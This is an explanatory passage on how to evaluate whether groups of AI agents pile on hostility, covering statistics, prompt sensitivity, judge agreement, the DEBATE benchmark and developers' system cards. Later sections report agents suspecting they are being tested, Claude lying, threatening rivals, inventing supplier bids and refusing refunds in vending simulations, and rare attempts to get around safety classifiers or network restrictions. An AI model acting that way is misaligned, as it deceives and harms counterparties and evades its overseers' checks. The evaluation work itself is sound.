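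If 20% of those messages are hostile, treating all 2,000 as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 4.5 points. Doubling the length of each chat would barely help, because the 4,000 messages would be equivalent to about 315 independent ones. Doubling the number of chats instead would make them equivalent to about 600.

The simplest sound method is to calculate one result per chat and compare chats between conditions. If the true share of chats that contain a pile-on rises from 10% to 20%, an experimenter needs about 200 chats per condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Experimenters should choose the main comparisons in advance, because ten independent comparisons with no real effect have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

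Two hundred chats based on one script still show only how agents respond to that script. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) simulated the exchange of opinions in networks of agents and found that small changes of wording, or even extra spaces, altered the results. They compared the agents with a reference model $f$, a formula that says how opinions should change. If $C(f, h_{\theta})$ is the average error of agents with prompt $\theta$, the sensitivity to a slightly different prompt $\theta + \epsilon$ is

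$$S = \left| C(f, h_{\theta}) - C(f, h_{\theta+\epsilon}) \right|.$$

The protest chat has no formula that gives the right answer, so an experimenter can't tell which wording produces the true result, though newer models may be less fragile than those available in 2024. A sensible substitute is to write at least five versions of the instructions and report $B$ for each. If the pile-on appears with only one version, it probably depends on a quirk of that prompt. The result may also depend on the subject of the dispute, so some chats should be about something other than a road.

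### Checking the judge

People can't read every message in thousands of chats, so a model will usually do the labelling. Human raters should check a sample from every condition without knowing which condition a message came from. The percentage of messages that the model and the raters label the same way can be misleading when hostile messages are rare.

| 1,000 messages (invented data) | Raters: hostile | Raters: not hostile |
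|---|---|---|
| Judge: hostile | 30 | 40 |
| Judge: not hostile | 10 | 920 |

The judge agrees with the raters on 95% of messages, but 40 of the 70 messages it calls hostile aren't. A judge that never called anything hostile would do slightly better, at 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is 89.6% for this table. Kappa is therefore 0.52, compared with 0 for the judge that never objects. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

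A judge's labels can also show a pile-on that didn't happen. If the judge reads the whole transcript, it may label an ambiguous message as an insult because the messages before it were insults, and $h(k)$ will then rise with $k$ even if the protesters' behaviour doesn't change. To avoid this, the judge should see only the official's lines and the message it is labelling. Some sarcasm will be harder to recognise, but the error will be about the same in every condition.

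The judge should preferably run on a model from a different family than the agents. Anderson recommends this for systems that monitor deployed agents, because copies of one model may fail in the same way, and this risk also applies to a judge.

### Role-play and recognising a test

A model may write insults because it treats the chat as fiction. Testing agents with and without a hostile persona, both alone and in a group, helps to measure this. Suppose a protester with no hostile persona attacks in 3% of its messages when alone with the official and 9% in a group, while one with a hostile persona attacks in 35% and 41%. The persona adds 32 points, and the group adds 6 with or without the persona. Someone who tested only hostile personas in groups might blame the group for the whole 41%. The word "protester" may also suggest anger to a model, so some chats should call the same agents "residents".

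A related problem is that agents may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic (2026) includes this in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In the Manager Coercion Bench, DeepSeek sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test. Dropping every chat in which an agent writes this would bias the results, because some models don't show their reasoning and others may suspect a test without writing it down.

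A better check is to tell the agents in some chats that they are in a simulation and say nothing about it in the others. If the two sets differ little, agents' unstated suspicions probably don't matter much either. If attacks double when agents know the chat is simulated, the rate in the other chats may be too high, because some of those agents will have guessed. The experimenter should also hide from the agents how hostility is scored, which the default version of the Manager Coercion Bench did not do.

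A test may find no problem because it was too mild. Anderson mentions an experiment in which harmful ideas that spread between agents were easy to contain, and suggests that researchers may find it hard to invent ideas that would spread well. Scripted insults could have the same problem, so it would be worth taking some from live chats that went badly.

### Comparison with human groups

Whether agents behave like people matters if researchers are using the chat to predict what real protesters would do, but not if developers want well-behaved agents. For that kind of prediction, *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected records from 2,788 people in the United States who discussed 107 contentious topics in groups of four.

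Each person first gave a private opinion on a six-point scale. In each of three rounds, everyone wrote a short public post and then chatted for about four minutes with a different member of the group. After the third round, everyone gave a final private opinion. The researchers built an agent for each person from that person's demographic details, initial opinion, reasons for it, and first post, and let the agents hold the rest of the discussion.

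To measure convergence, Chuang and colleagues used the change in the standard deviation (SD) of a group's opinions:

$$\Delta SD = SD_{\text{after}} - SD_{\text{before}}$$

If a group's members start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 and end at 3, 3, 4 and 4, the SD falls from 2.1 to 0.5, so $\Delta SD$ is −1.6. The human groups' private opinions converged by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.34 for agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. In public posts, the figures were 0.08 and 0.18, but the reported standard errors (0.17 and 0.14) are larger than the difference, so the private result is more convincing. Two other small models also converged too much.

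Agents generally moved towards their partners' opinions, as people did, but responded too strongly. In one example, a person who distrusted the mainstream news at the start still distrusted it in the last public post. The agent built from that person said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

Training on the human messages made the agents behave more like people. Convergence fell to 0.11 in public and 0.06 in private, slightly less than in the human groups. But the agents' errors were consistently larger when they continued from their own messages than when they continued a real human conversation. Testing one reply at a time will therefore miss some of the differences that build up in a full chat.

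Matching the average convergence isn't enough, because the wrong agents may be the ones that change their minds. Chuang and colleagues therefore also compared each agent's change of opinion with that of its human counterpart:

$$E_{\text{update}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\left(x_i^{\text{after}} - x_i^{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{agent}} - \left(x_i^{\text{after}} - x_i^{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{human}}\right|$$

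If a person moves from 2 to 3 and the agent moves from 2 to 5, the error for that pair is 2. The error measures how closely the agent matches the person, not how good its judgment is. For example, one topic was whether the position of the planets at a person's birth can influence their personality. An agent adds to the error if it stops believing in this influence while its human counterpart still believes in it.

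The benchmark also used a model to judge the messages. The judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether a message was valid and on topic. Two human raters agreed with each other on 96.8% of a separate sample, with a kappa of 0.89. Chuang and colleagues got the same overall pattern of stance results with a second judge and with human labels. Checking results in both ways is a good standard for a new evaluation.

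*DEBATE* can show whether the protesters converge more than people do, but not whether people would pile on. Its participants spoke in pairs about topics chosen because people disagree on them, so nobody faced a united group. Finding out whether people would pile on would require new data from a human version of the protest chat, with careful limits on what the person playing the official has to endure.

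### What developers' system cards cover

A system card is the report on capability and safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that system cards contained almost no tests of groups of agents. He names two exceptions: some basic capability tests in the Claude Opus 5 card and a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports his description. Its multi-agent testing section, under capabilities, covers web research (BrowseComp) and programming (ProgramBench). The alignment assessment has headings for cooperation with misuse, misleading users and inappropriate refusal to cooperate, but none for conformity, groupthink or hostility within a group. A broader heading could still include some of these cases.

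Anderson slightly understates how long developers have run such capability tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, already had a section on multi-agent search. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a multi-agent system scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, compared with 83.73% for the best single agent. These scores show that several agents can find more answers than one, but not whether an agent with the right answer gave it up.

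The vending simulations give more evidence about conduct. In Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the later Opus 5 breaking truces, inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds.

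The threats are the closest thing to bullying in these tests. However, each agent competes for its own profit, so the simulation can't show whether an agent attacks someone because its peers did. A useful follow-up would be to run the same business with one rival and then with several that had already agreed to drive it out.

Rates in system cards can also be hard to apply to groups. The Opus 5 card reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. At that rate, up to 1% of group chats with 100 responses could include such an attempt. If the attempts were clustered, fewer chats would be affected, but each of those would contain more attempts. A rate per conversation, reported with the number of agents involved, would be easier to interpret.

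Anthropic has tested groups more thoroughly outside its system cards. Its August 2026 report includes the tests with hidden facts, lying scouts and agents with conflicting orders. It also counts whole episodes instead of messages. With 400 episodes per model, a success rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, if the episodes are independent.

None of those experiments measures a pile-on, but a developer could add the scripted pile-on test to a system card with little extra work. The table for $B$ has seven different versions of the transcript, and each trial needs one live reply, so running 200 trials per version would take 1,400 replies.
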